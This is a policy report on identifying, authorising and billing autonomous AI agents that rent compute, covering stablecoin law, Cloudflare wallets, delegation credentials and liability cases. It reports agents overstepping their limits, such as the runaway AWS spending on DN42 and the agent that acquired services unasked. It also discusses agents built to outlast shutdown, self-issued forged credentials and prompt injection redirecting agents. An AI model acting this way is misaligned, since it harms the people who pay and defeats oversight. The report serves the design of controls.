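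The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, gives stablecoin issuers explicit duties. It takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest. Issuers must hold safe assets, such as cash and short-term Treasury bills, worth at least as much as their tokens in circulation, and publish details of these reserves every month. They also come under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. They must:

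- identify and verify their account holders
- keep records, and monitor and report suspicious transactions
- run a programme for complying with sanctions
- have the technical means to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions
- carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize tokens.

The identity check has limited effect here because an issuer's account holders are mostly businesses that buy tokens from it directly. An agent that receives USDC from another wallet has no account with Circle, and the Act does not explicitly require issuers to identify everyone who later holds a token. Issuers must, however, be able to freeze a token no matter who holds it, and this duty is the part of the law most likely to affect an agent without a principal.

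Facilitators can also stop a payment. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. It checks addresses, so a new wallet with no known link to a sanctioned person would probably pass. A seller can skip the check by verifying and settling payments itself.

The host can always switch off its server, and it is much easier to find than a wallet's owner because it has premises, electricity bills and suppliers. Conway needs somewhere to put its physical servers, so a data center or landlord presumably knows who it is, but Conway can identify its own customer only by a wallet. This is the reseller problem from the previous section, except that the chain has one fewer named party.

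A law could require the host to find out more. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal (for foreign customers) and India's directions both call for a customer's name, and a wallet address does not meet that requirement. A service designed to have no human accounts would have to change its business to comply with either.

The agent also needs a model to decide what to do. Conway's description lists Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which their developers sell only through their own services and approved partners. Conway or one of its suppliers must therefore have an account with a developer or partner. If Anthropic noticed an automaton committing fraud, it could block the account. This might cut off all of Conway's customers, since Anthropic might not be able to tell them apart.

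An agent can avoid this dependence by running a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.5, which Conway also lists, but this is expensive. A server with eight H100s, which can run a large model, would cost $600 a day at the example's price, while the server in Conway's description, for an agent that calls its model over the internet, costs $5. Running its own model therefore makes it much harder for an agent to earn enough to cover its costs, which is one of the two conditions that Qu and colleagues set for agents that outlast attempts to stop them.

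### Cloudflare's wallets with optional identity

In August 2026, Cloudflare announced a compromise between a named account and an anonymous wallet. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes an Account Wallet for the person or company that owns a Cloudflare account. From it, the owner can create a Virtual Wallet for each agent, with an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment size.

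Each account can also claim a name under cloudflare.pay, which the owner can pass on to agents. In Papper's example, a research agent uses research.example.cloudflare.pay, so a seller can see which organisation it belongs to. Using the name is "completely optional", and sellers can decide whether to treat named agents better. Papper says unnamed agents, like people who use VPNs, aren't necessarily untrustworthy but have to prove themselves more.

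Making names optional is somewhat at odds with the launch publicity. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, thinks businesses need to know who is behind the agents that visit them. With optional names, a seller learns this only if the agent's owner chooses to disclose it or the seller requires it. A compute provider could reasonably require a name for a GPU but not for a one-cent query. Visa and Mastercard are pursuing a related idea by attaching signed permissions to agents' card payments.

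An unnamed agent would still be linked to a Cloudflare account, where an investigator could start. How much that helps depends on how the owner opened the account and funded the wallet. Roberts (2026), in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*, describes funding by bank transfer, which would connect the wallet to someone a bank has identified. Papper says that eligible users will also be able to add stablecoins they already own. If the owner funded the wallet that way, Cloudflare might have little more than an email address unless it checked the owner's identity itself.

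A name can also mislead. InfoQ reports that a man found someone else had claimed his company's name and several variants, and complained that Cloudflare had not checked whether the claimant owned the matching web domain. If the same happened to the transcription company, an impostor's agent could order servers under a name that looked like the company's, and a provider might trust that agent more than one with no name.

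InfoQ also finds gaps in the spending controls. Each control checks a single payment against a fixed limit, and none can express a rule about several payments. The transcription company could give its agent $150 and approve two GPU hosts, but it could not set the wallet to refuse payment to the second host once the agent had paid the first. It also could not require a founder's approval the first time the agent used a new seller.

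Cloudflare has not said how its allowance handles simultaneous payments. Suppose an agent with a $150 allowance sends $100 to each of five hosts at once. If the wallet checks all five payments before deducting any of them, each one passes and the agent spends $500. Cloudflare could prevent this by reserving the money as soon as it approves each payment.

Nobody could test this at launch, because users could only reserve names. By the end of September, Cloudflare was running a closed trial of its Monetization Gateway, which lets websites charge agents through x402. The trial was limited to eligible American buyers and sellers. Cloudflare plans to make the gateway widely available by early 2027, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

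## Credentials that tie an agent to its principal

When the transcription company's agent orders a GPU by any of the routes described so far, the host may learn a name, a card number or a wallet address, but not what the company told the agent to do. A delegation credential is meant to supply that information. The agent presents it with its order, as a signed digital record of which agent may do what, for whom and until when. The cryptography is decades old and works well. The harder problems are deciding whose signature to trust, passing limits from one agent to the next, and getting compute providers to ask for such credentials at all.

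### What an identifier can name

A phrase like "the transcription company's agent" leaves open what exactly the host is identifying. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, separate four possibilities:

- the model, meaning the trained network, which software can fingerprint from its weights (the numbers it learned in training)
- the configured agent, meaning a model with particular instructions, tools and permissions
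- the running instance, meaning one program on one machine at one time
- the principal for whom the agent acts.

Thousands of companies use the same model, and one company may run the same configured agent on fifty servers. If the transcription company's server attacks somebody, the host needs to know which instance to switch off and which principal to call. Knowing the model would help with neither, though it might help explain the fault.

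Engineers are best at identifying individual running programs. SPIFFE, the most mature standard in the review, gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking details such as which cloud machine it runs on and which software package it came from. The certificate shows that a known program is making the request, but not which AI model the program uses or what it will do next.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a fingerprint of the model and a record of its normal behaviour to an agent's credentials, so that a change in behaviour would reveal that someone had secretly swapped the model. Such swaps may be hard to detect in practice, because a model can respond differently to the same input and an agent's behaviour depends on its task.

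### A credential for the two-day rental

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that builds on OpenID Connect, the standard behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. For the transcription company, the credential might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Issuer** | The founder who signs it; the company's login service confirms who she is |
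| **Principal** | The transcription company |
| **Agent key** | A fingerprint of the agent's public key |
| **Permitted action** | Start, use and delete one server with one GPU at one named host |
| **Spending limit** | $150 in total |
| **Expiry** | Three days after signing |
| **Status address** | A web address where the host can check whether the founder has cancelled it |
| **Signature** | The founder's, covering all the other fields |

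To issue what South and colleagues call a delegation token, the founder signs in to the login service and receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The founder registers the agent with the login service, which issues an agent-ID token describing it. She then signs the delegation token, which includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent without invalidating the signature.

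South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn the founder's instructions into fixed rules, which she then reviews. They prefer rules about resources, such as one server at one host, because ordinary software can enforce them even if somebody tricks the agent. Rules about tasks are harder to enforce because a host can't tell, for example, when training has ended and the server should be deleted. The expiry date has to serve as a crude substitute. The founder might also approve rules that misstate her instructions because she didn't read them closely, especially if she gets such requests all day.

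The agent presents the tokens when it asks the host for a server. It also signs each request with its private key. Otherwise, anyone who copied the tokens could place an order, as they could with an ordinary API token. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a version that ties this key to the agent's hardware, so that copying the agent's files to another machine would not copy the key.

The host then checks that:

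1. it trusts the login service, and that service really signed the ID token and the agent-ID token
2. the founder signed the delegation token, and the hashes match
3. the agent's key signed this particular request
4. the credential has not expired and nobody has cancelled it
5. the order is for one GPU server and costs no more than what remains of the $150.

If the agent asks for twenty servers, the last check fails. A spending cap alone might not stop that order, because twenty servers for 2.4 hours each cost $150, the same as one server for two days.

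That check also depends on how much the agent has already spent, which isn't in the credential. Each host sees only its own sales, so if the founder had approved two hosts, the agent could spend $150 at each. She can avoid this by naming a single host, as in the table, but then the agent can't shop around.

In *Agent Authenticator*, after the first check, the host stores the agent's public key with the human's account and gives the agent a short-lived token that works only with that key. The host then doesn't have to repeat every step for each command. It can later remove the agent's key without locking out the human.

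### Hiring another agent

Suppose the agent finds that the company's recordings are in the wrong format and hires a second agent to convert them. The second agent needs a small $20 server without a GPU. The company's agent writes a credential for the second agent, with a lower spending limit and an earlier expiry, and signs it with its own key.

In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the verifier works up the chain of credentials from the newest. For each one, it checks that the signature is valid, that the limits fall within those of the credential above, and that nobody has cancelled it. If any credential is invalid at the time of the check, the whole chain is invalid. *Agent Authenticator* similarly prevents a new credential from adding hosts or actions or extending the expiry date.

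Comparing limits can be difficult. The founder permitted one server with a GPU, and the converting agent wants one without. That machine is cheaper and weaker, but it is also a second server. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that narrowing a permission requires an agreed ordering of permissions, and that this ordering differs between fields. Compute providers would have to agree on an ordering for chips, hours and locations. Otherwise, one host might accept a credential that another rejects.

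The spending limit is a separate problem. The converting agent's $20 is within the founder's $150, so comparing the two credentials reveals no violation. But the GPU already costs $150, so the two purchases total $170. To catch this, somebody has to add up what every agent in the chain spends. The founder could sign a new credential that allows two servers, at most one with a GPU, and $170 in total spending. If the agents bought from different hosts, though, the hosts would need a shared count of servers and spending to enforce it.

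### Cancelling a credential

The simplest way to end a credential is to let it expire. This protects against abandoned agents in the same way as AWS's renewal rule, but within three days instead of 90. The protection loses most of its value if the company's software renews credentials automatically.

If the founder wants to stop the agent sooner, she marks the credential as cancelled at its status address. A host that checks that address once an hour might honour a cancelled credential for almost an hour. The OpenID Foundation has a standard for notifying other companies of such changes immediately. *Agent Authenticator* uses it to destroy an agent's keys when the login service revokes the access those keys depend on.

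Like the expiry of AWS credentials, cancellation doesn't by itself stop a server that is already running. Switching the server off at once would end an attack, but if the founder had cancelled by mistake, it could also destroy nearly two days of training. The rental contract would have to specify whether the host should switch the server off immediately.

If the converting agent also works for another company, the founder's cancellation shouldn't interrupt that work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design, VERA, that cancels individual links between agents, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid chain of permission leads to it.

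### OAuth tokens and verifiable credentials

OAuth, the standard behind Cloudflare's consent screen, already supports some of this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the agent impersonates the founder, its token names only her, so the host cannot tell the two apart. An agent that uses an engineer's AWS credentials impersonates the engineer in much the same way. Under delegation, the token names both the founder, in its "sub" (subject) field, and the agent, in its "act" (actor) field.

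When the company's agent hands work to the converting agent, a new token can name the converting agent in the "act" field and nest the company's agent inside it. A host can then see which agents have handled the job. But under the standard, the host must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as background information.

The new token doesn't have to be narrower than the old one either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this objection, noting that "recording a delegation chain is not the same as attenuating [narrowing] it". The exchange doesn't tie the two tokens together, so cancelling the founder's token may leave the converting agent's token working until it expires. McGuinness's draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors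 or show what kind of actor each one is.

OAuth also normally requires a person to be present to consent, which is awkward if the agent finds a cheap GPU at three in the morning. An extension lets the agent request approval through the login service, which sends a prompt to the founder's phone. This would suit an occasional server rental, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that it cannot keep up with agents that act constantly.

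Verifiable credentials depend less on a central login service. An issuer signs a set of claims, the holder keeps them in a digital wallet, and anyone who trusts the issuer can check the signature. For example, the transcription company's bank could issue a credential confirming that it had verified the company's identity. The agent could show this credential to the GPU host. The host would then benefit from an identity check that normally stays inside the bank.

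South and colleagues see a privacy advantage in verifiable credentials, because the company can show the host only the claims it needs. With OpenID Connect, the login service can track which providers an agent visits. But OpenID Connect has much better-tested tools for renewing and cancelling tokens, so they expect most organisations to combine the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds verifiable credentials promising for use between organisations but immature, mainly because nobody has settled which issuers to trust or how to handle revocation.

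### IDs for agents that are already running

A delegation credential lets a principal give an agent authority. The IDs proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) are instead meant for somebody who has encountered an agent and wants to know more about it. Each ID covers one instance, which means roughly one user's session with an AI system, not one program on one machine. The ID contains a unique identifier and other information, such as who runs the system, what incidents it has been involved in and which other instances created this one.

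A GPU host could rely on such an ID only if nobody had altered it in transit, its stated author had written it, and it belonged to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can largely ensure these three conditions. The host would also have to trust the author and the accuracy of the information, two issues that Chan, Kolt and colleagues set aside.

The links between instances' IDs are the most useful feature for tracing agents that copy themselves. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates several others, perhaps through different AI companies, and has them make scam phone calls. Police follow the links from the callers' IDs to the original agent and its user. The same method could connect copies of an agent on different GPU hosts. But a user can break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

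The proposal relies on deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users, to issue the IDs. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own rented server has no deployer. For such agents, Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites, but they leave the details to future work. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, so an equivalent for agents could easily issue an ID without establishing that anyone is responsible for the agent. They recommend limited experiments in which agents without an ID can still use services.

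*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from identity binding, which is authenticating a person or company and linking them to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal action, much as a licence plate can be traced to a driver through a registry.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry of this kind, based on a workshop of 25 experts. They say an agent might have to provide more than a basic ID for some activities, including renting AI chips. They also want IDs that can be used to track agents that split, copy themselves or merge. Whether such IDs should be compulsory is a separate policy question.

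### Payment mandates, signed requests and "know your agent" services

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, comes closest to the founder's credential. It uses signed records called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes one for the checkout and one for the payment, each with an open and a closed form. The founder could sign open mandates for one GPU server at up to $150 and would not need to be present for the purchase. Once the agent had chosen a server, the host would sign the exact order. The closed mandates would include a hash of that order, so nobody could change the chip or the price without being detected.

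Depending on the arrangement, either the user signs the mandates with their own credential or the agent's provider signs them with its key. If the provider signs, the GPU host has the provider's word that the founder agreed, but not the founder's signature. AP2 is also about purchases, so a mandate to rent a server would show that the agent was allowed to rent it, but not what the founder's company wanted the agent to do with it.

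Under a set of draft standards known as Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator publishes a public key on its website, and the bot signs its requests with the matching private key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began doing this in 2025, and both Cloudflare and AWS can check the signatures. A GPU host that received such a request would know that it came from OpenAI's software, but not which of OpenAI's users had asked for the server.

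Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. A merchant can check that a request comes from a Visa-approved agent and that the agent is there to buy something. The agent can also pass on details that help the merchant recognise a returning customer. This could give a GPU host more information than a card number does, although Visa's approval of an agent doesn't cover everything its users ask it to do.

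"Know your agent" services check an agent before it deals with anyone. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched, which applies customer identity checks to software, and HUMAN Security, which helps websites distinguish authorised agents from malicious bots. "Know your agent" has no fixed meaning, so an agent could be "verified" because its owner showed a passport or because its developer filled in a form. These checks also don't restrict a second agent that the verified one delegates its work to.

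| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | What a valid check shows | What a GPU host still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AP2 mandates** | The user or the agent's provider | Someone approved this purchase, or limits that cover it | The purpose of the server; possibly the buyer's legal name |
| **Web Bot Auth** | The bot's operator | Which operator's software sent the request | The user and the user's instructions |
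| **Visa's protocol** | Visa and the agent's operator | An approved agent has come to buy | The limits the user set |
| **"Know your agent" services** | The checking company | The agent passed that company's check | What the agent has done since; any agents it hires |

### Adoption by late 2026

None of the sign-up routes described earlier requires a credential like the founder's. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that protocols for identifying agents were still at an early stage. Companies have made more progress with their internal systems. For example, Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

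Even inside companies, most agents don't have their own identity. A 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, found that 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% relied on shared API keys. Only 24.4% could fully see which agents were communicating with each other. Gravitee sells tools for managing agents, so it benefits from making the problem look large, but the figures fit the AWS cases in which agents used an engineer's login.

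Payments between agents and websites are growing quickly, but most include no proof of the agent's principal. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the x402 project's report of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days. The x402 protocol does not require a name. A compute provider that required a delegation credential today would turn away most agents, including honest ones.

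### Weaknesses in the protocols

Jiang and colleagues examined AP2, x402 and two other payment protocols with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They described each protocol as a set of rules for what the parties send and record. Given an attacker who controls the network, Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that breaks a chosen requirement, such as that one authorisation must not cause two payments. It either finds such a sequence or proves that none exists in the model. The researchers also assumed that the agent itself might repeat requests, alter details or choose the wrong service.

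Of their 86 checks, 46 reproduced known problems or served as calibration, and 40 exposed inconsistencies that nobody had documented. They tested the new x402 findings on three implementations and confirmed ten representative findings with demonstrations or traces. The rest may not all lead to practical attacks. But the results are worrying for anyone who relies on signatures, because every step in a purchase can be valid while the whole purchase differs from what the user authorised.

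Replay can make a company pay for two servers with one permission. This happens if the agent's order times out, the agent sends it again, and the host treats the two messages as separate orders. An attacker who intercepted the message could cause the same thing deliberately. A unique number in each request, like the one in an x402 payment, prevents this only if the host keeps a record of the numbers it has already received.

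A permission can also go out of date while its signature remains valid. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that an agent may keep acting after the person who authorised it has lost the power to authorise it. If a founder signs the agent's credential on Friday and leaves the company on Saturday, the host will probably still accept the credential on Sunday unless somebody cancels it. Even before she left, the login service may have confirmed only that she worked there, without showing whether she could spend the company's money.

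They work for ChainIT, which sells a remedy. Its system checks a person's current authority at the time of purchase, reserves the money so the agent can't spend it twice, and issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction. But each host would have to connect to the system, and the transcription company would have to keep an up-to-date record of who may approve what, which a six-person firm could easily forget to do.

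Tracing authorisation through a long chain of agents remains an unsolved problem in practice. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, three or four agents down a chain, which human had authorised an action. Researchers have since proposed several that might, including *AGENTCAP* and *InterSAGE* (2026), which also compares some of its rivals. One of those rivals attaches rules that the verifier must evaluate at every step, and another records a human's approval in a series of signatures. A host that supports one format may not be able to read another, so an agent that hires help from another company may hold a credential that its chosen host can't read.

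Hosts also have no common list of issuers to trust. When you visit a website, your browser checks the site's certificate against a list of certificate authorities that the browser's maker has approved. A GPU host that receives an agent's credential has to decide for itself whether to trust the login service that issued it. One service may have checked company documents and another only an email address, but signatures from both look equally valid.

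Blockchain-based identifiers don't solve this problem, because anyone can create them. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid ones at negligible cost.

### What a valid credential establishes

If all five checks succeed, the host knows that someone with the founder's signing key approved limits, that a program with the agent's key sent this order, and that the order is within those limits. It also knows that nobody had reported a cancellation when it last looked. It can name the company only if the login service or another issuer has properly verified the company's identity.

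The host does not know whether the agent is still trying to do what the founder asked. Text planted on a web page could have redirected it an hour after she signed, and the agent's keys and tokens would still work. Unless the key is tied to hardware, a thief or a hundred copies of the agent could also be using it.

The credential also covers the order much better than it covers how the agent uses the server. The agent could stay within its limits of one GPU server, two days and $150, and still use the server to send spam. Checking the credential would not reveal this, so the host would have to detect the spam some other way. The host would then at least know whom to contact, and could show that the company had authorised the rental.

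A shell company controlled by a hacking group can sign a credential as easily as an honest company can, so a hidden principal (case C) stays hidden unless the issuer checks who controls the company. An agent that nobody directs (case D) could create its own credential by generating two key pairs, naming one "founder" and using it to sign a credential for the other. The signatures would be valid, and the host would catch the deception only if it refused to trust whoever had vouched for the "founder".

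## Who is liable for what an agent buys

A signed credential would help a GPU host prove what the transcription company had agreed to, but the company usually owes the money even without one. American law generally treats an order placed by someone's software as that person's own order. The law is much less settled when a rented server harms a stranger. One rental could bring the company a bill from the host, a claim for damages from the stranger and a fine from a regulator. Each would have to prove something different, so the company might be liable to one but not the others.

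### Software as its user's instrument

Under the law of agency, if an office assistant with no purchasing authority orders twenty servers, her employer may be able to refuse the bill, unless it gave the seller reason to think she had that authority. The seller can then try to recover its loss from the assistant. These rules don't work for software, which can't consent to anything or be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, therefore classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

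If the agent is an instrument, the transcription company loses a possible defence. It could argue that a human agent had exceeded her authority, but an instrument's order for twenty servers is the company's own act, whatever the founder intended.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, applies the same idea to contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as any program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows two such programs to make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they agreed to. The company's agent and a host's automatic sign-up system could therefore bind both businesses without anyone at the company knowing.

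UETA also determines whose contract it is. An electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary includes acts by the person's electronic agent. The host can prove this by any means, such as login records or a signature. The drafters thought AI might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

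The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prohibits denying a contract legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This condition is easy to meet when a founder gives an agent her company's card, but hard to meet in case D, where there may be no such person.

UETA also lets individuals cancel some orders they place by mistake when dealing with someone else's software. If a founder typed 20 instead of 1 into a host's automated order form, and the form gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel as long as she told the host promptly and hadn't benefited from the servers. If her own agent orders twenty servers by mistake, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous.

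### When neither side expected the order

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has more detailed rules for such errors. A model law is a text for national legislatures to copy, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on this one in December 2024. According to an UNCITRAL working paper, one reason for writing it was that people may find it hard to trace an autonomous system's output to the will of a particular party.

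Article 7 avoids that difficulty by basing attribution on who used the system. If the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed, in UNCITRAL's words, to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to prevent attribution.

Article 8 makes a limited exception. The host can't rely on an order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the host knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. An order for twenty servers from a new customer looks much like any other order, so the host would normally have no reason to know it was unexpected, and the company would have to pay.

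A delegation credential could change that result. If the agent's credential permitted one server and the host supplied twenty, the host should have known something was wrong. Better still, the company and the host could agree beforehand that only orders within a valid credential count as the company's. Customers therefore have a good reason to send credentials, but hosts may prefer not to receive them, since a host that never saw a credential can more easily claim it didn't know the limits. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard clauses for businesses that contract through automated systems. The European Law Institute, which is running the project with UNCITRAL, had not adopted the May 2026 draft.

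The leading court case on mistakes between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight cut its software off from outside market prices, and the exchange soon ran short of orders. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when orders ran short. That software sold about 309 ether at roughly 250 times the market rate to customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

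Quoine argued that the sales were void because of a mistake that B2C2 had known about. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. He hadn't chosen the fallback price to exploit somebody's error, so the majority upheld the contracts.

That reasoning suits software that always gives the same output for the same input, and the court confined it to such programs. It doesn't transfer well to a language model, because the engineers who trained the model know nothing about the transcription company's order, and the founder who gave the instructions didn't write the software. A court might look at the founder's knowledge instead. Suppose a host's price list mistakenly offered H100s at one cent an hour and the agent rented 500 of them.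 The founder never contemplated that, so the company might get to keep its bargain. The dissenting judge in *Quoine* would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test is closer to Article 8 and would probably let the host cancel.

Businesses have also tried to avoid liability for what their own software does. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot that had told a grieving customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. According to the tribunal, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the argument failed, and in 2024 the tribunal awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars, including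 interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, and this one concerned a seller's software, not a buyer's. Still, it would be odd to hold a business liable for what its program tells customers but not for what its program orders.

### Provider terms and card refunds

For an existing account, the contract often settles liability without anyone having to consider attribution. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. That includes purchases by an agent that misreads its instructions or by someone who steals the account's access keys. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for a single day after attackers stole its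 keys and used them to run AI models. He also reports that cloud billing data lags spending by about a day, so a budget alert may arrive after an agent has overspent.

The host's terms are a weaker basis for billing the user when the agent accepted them itself, because the host then has to show that the acceptance was the user's act. To do that, it needs the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) or a similar law.

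A founder might try her card company instead. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and this limit generally protects small companies as well as consumers. For debit cards and bank transfers, the federal limits protect only consumer accounts. The limit is $50 for someone who reports the problem within two business days and $500 or more for someone who waits.

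Both sets of rules fit agents badly. They define unauthorised use as use by another person who lacked authority, where the account holder got no benefit. An AI agent isn't a person, and the founder gave it the card. If the servers did any useful work, she benefited too. Her claim would be much stronger if an attacker had planted text that made the agent spend money on the attacker's behalf, because another person would then be involved. A refund from the card company wouldn't cancel her debt to the host, which could still demand payment under its contract.

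### Two purchases that nobody wanted

In May 2026, somebody's agent rented AWS servers to scan DN42, a hobby network where volunteers practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent began with five large machines for a task that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. When the deployment failed, the agent kept repeating it, and each attempt created more servers and load balancers (machines that spread traffic among servers). The bill reached $6,531.30 in about 24 hours. Five machines of that type cost roughly $250 a day at AWS's list prices, so most of the bill must have come from other things, mainly the duplicates.

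Cross appears to be wrong in naming the blogger Lan Tian as the operator. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) writes as someone who encountered the agent and tried to work out what its operator wanted. His post has sections on "gaslighting" the agent and on wasting its AWS traffic. If DN42 members deliberately increased the bill, the operator might have had a claim against them, though probably not a defence against AWS.

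The operator may also have approved part of the plan. StackOne, a company that sells tools for AI agents, suggests that he did so with the words "Continue immediately without delay". If so, the first five servers could count as authorised, and the incident would be a mixture of cases A and B. AWS's terms don't distinguish between the two, and the operator owed the whole amount.

A message under the agent's account name requested a refund on the grounds that the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. If software is an instrument, that argument fails. AWS nevertheless reduced the bill by about 71%, to $1,894, and the operator asked the DN42 community for donations. Cloud companies often forgive part of an accidental bill, but customers have no right to a reduction. StackOne reports that the agent now has a restricted AWS key and a strict limit on its scanning speed. Both measures would have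 been available before the incident.

Christian Posta's case is harder because he hadn't asked his agent to buy anything. He wanted a computer problem fixed, and the agent also obtained AWS services. According to Smith, Posta wasn't sure what else the agent had touched. Smith tells the story second-hand, in an article about a product that Posta's employer had just released, and doesn't report whether AWS charged Posta or whether he already had an account.

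If Posta had an account, AWS's terms would probably cover the new services. If the agent opened one for him, the wording of Article 7 matters because he used the system, but arguably not "for that purpose". But an unexpected result isn't a defence by itself, and AWS had no way of knowing that he was surprised. An American court might hold him to the contract because he gave the agent access to whatever it used to sign up. The result could also depend on whether he cancelled as soon as he noticed, which would give him a fair argument that he never agreed, or kept using the services, which would probably count as accepting them.

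### Whether the user's permission binds the provider

If a provider wants to keep agents out, the user's permission doesn't count for much. The main case is about shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

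Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 the trial judge in Amazon's case agreed that users' permission wasn't enough and issued an injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

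The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The ruling's central line is "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

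The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not hold that a user's permission binds the platform. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, in the same few days. Amazon relied on contract law in both disputes. Such claims can succeed. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how LinkedIn lost an appeal under the CFAA against a company that collected data from its site, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

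A GPU host could likewise ban agents in its terms, or admit only those with a credential, and close the accounts of customers who ignored this. Ropes & Gray stress that the ruling depended on how Comet works, so a host might have a stronger hacking claim than Amazon if the agent ran on servers run by the agent's developer and contacted the host directly. But most compute providers want programs to place orders, and publish interfaces for them. They more often have trouble with agents that have a valid login but a harmful goal.

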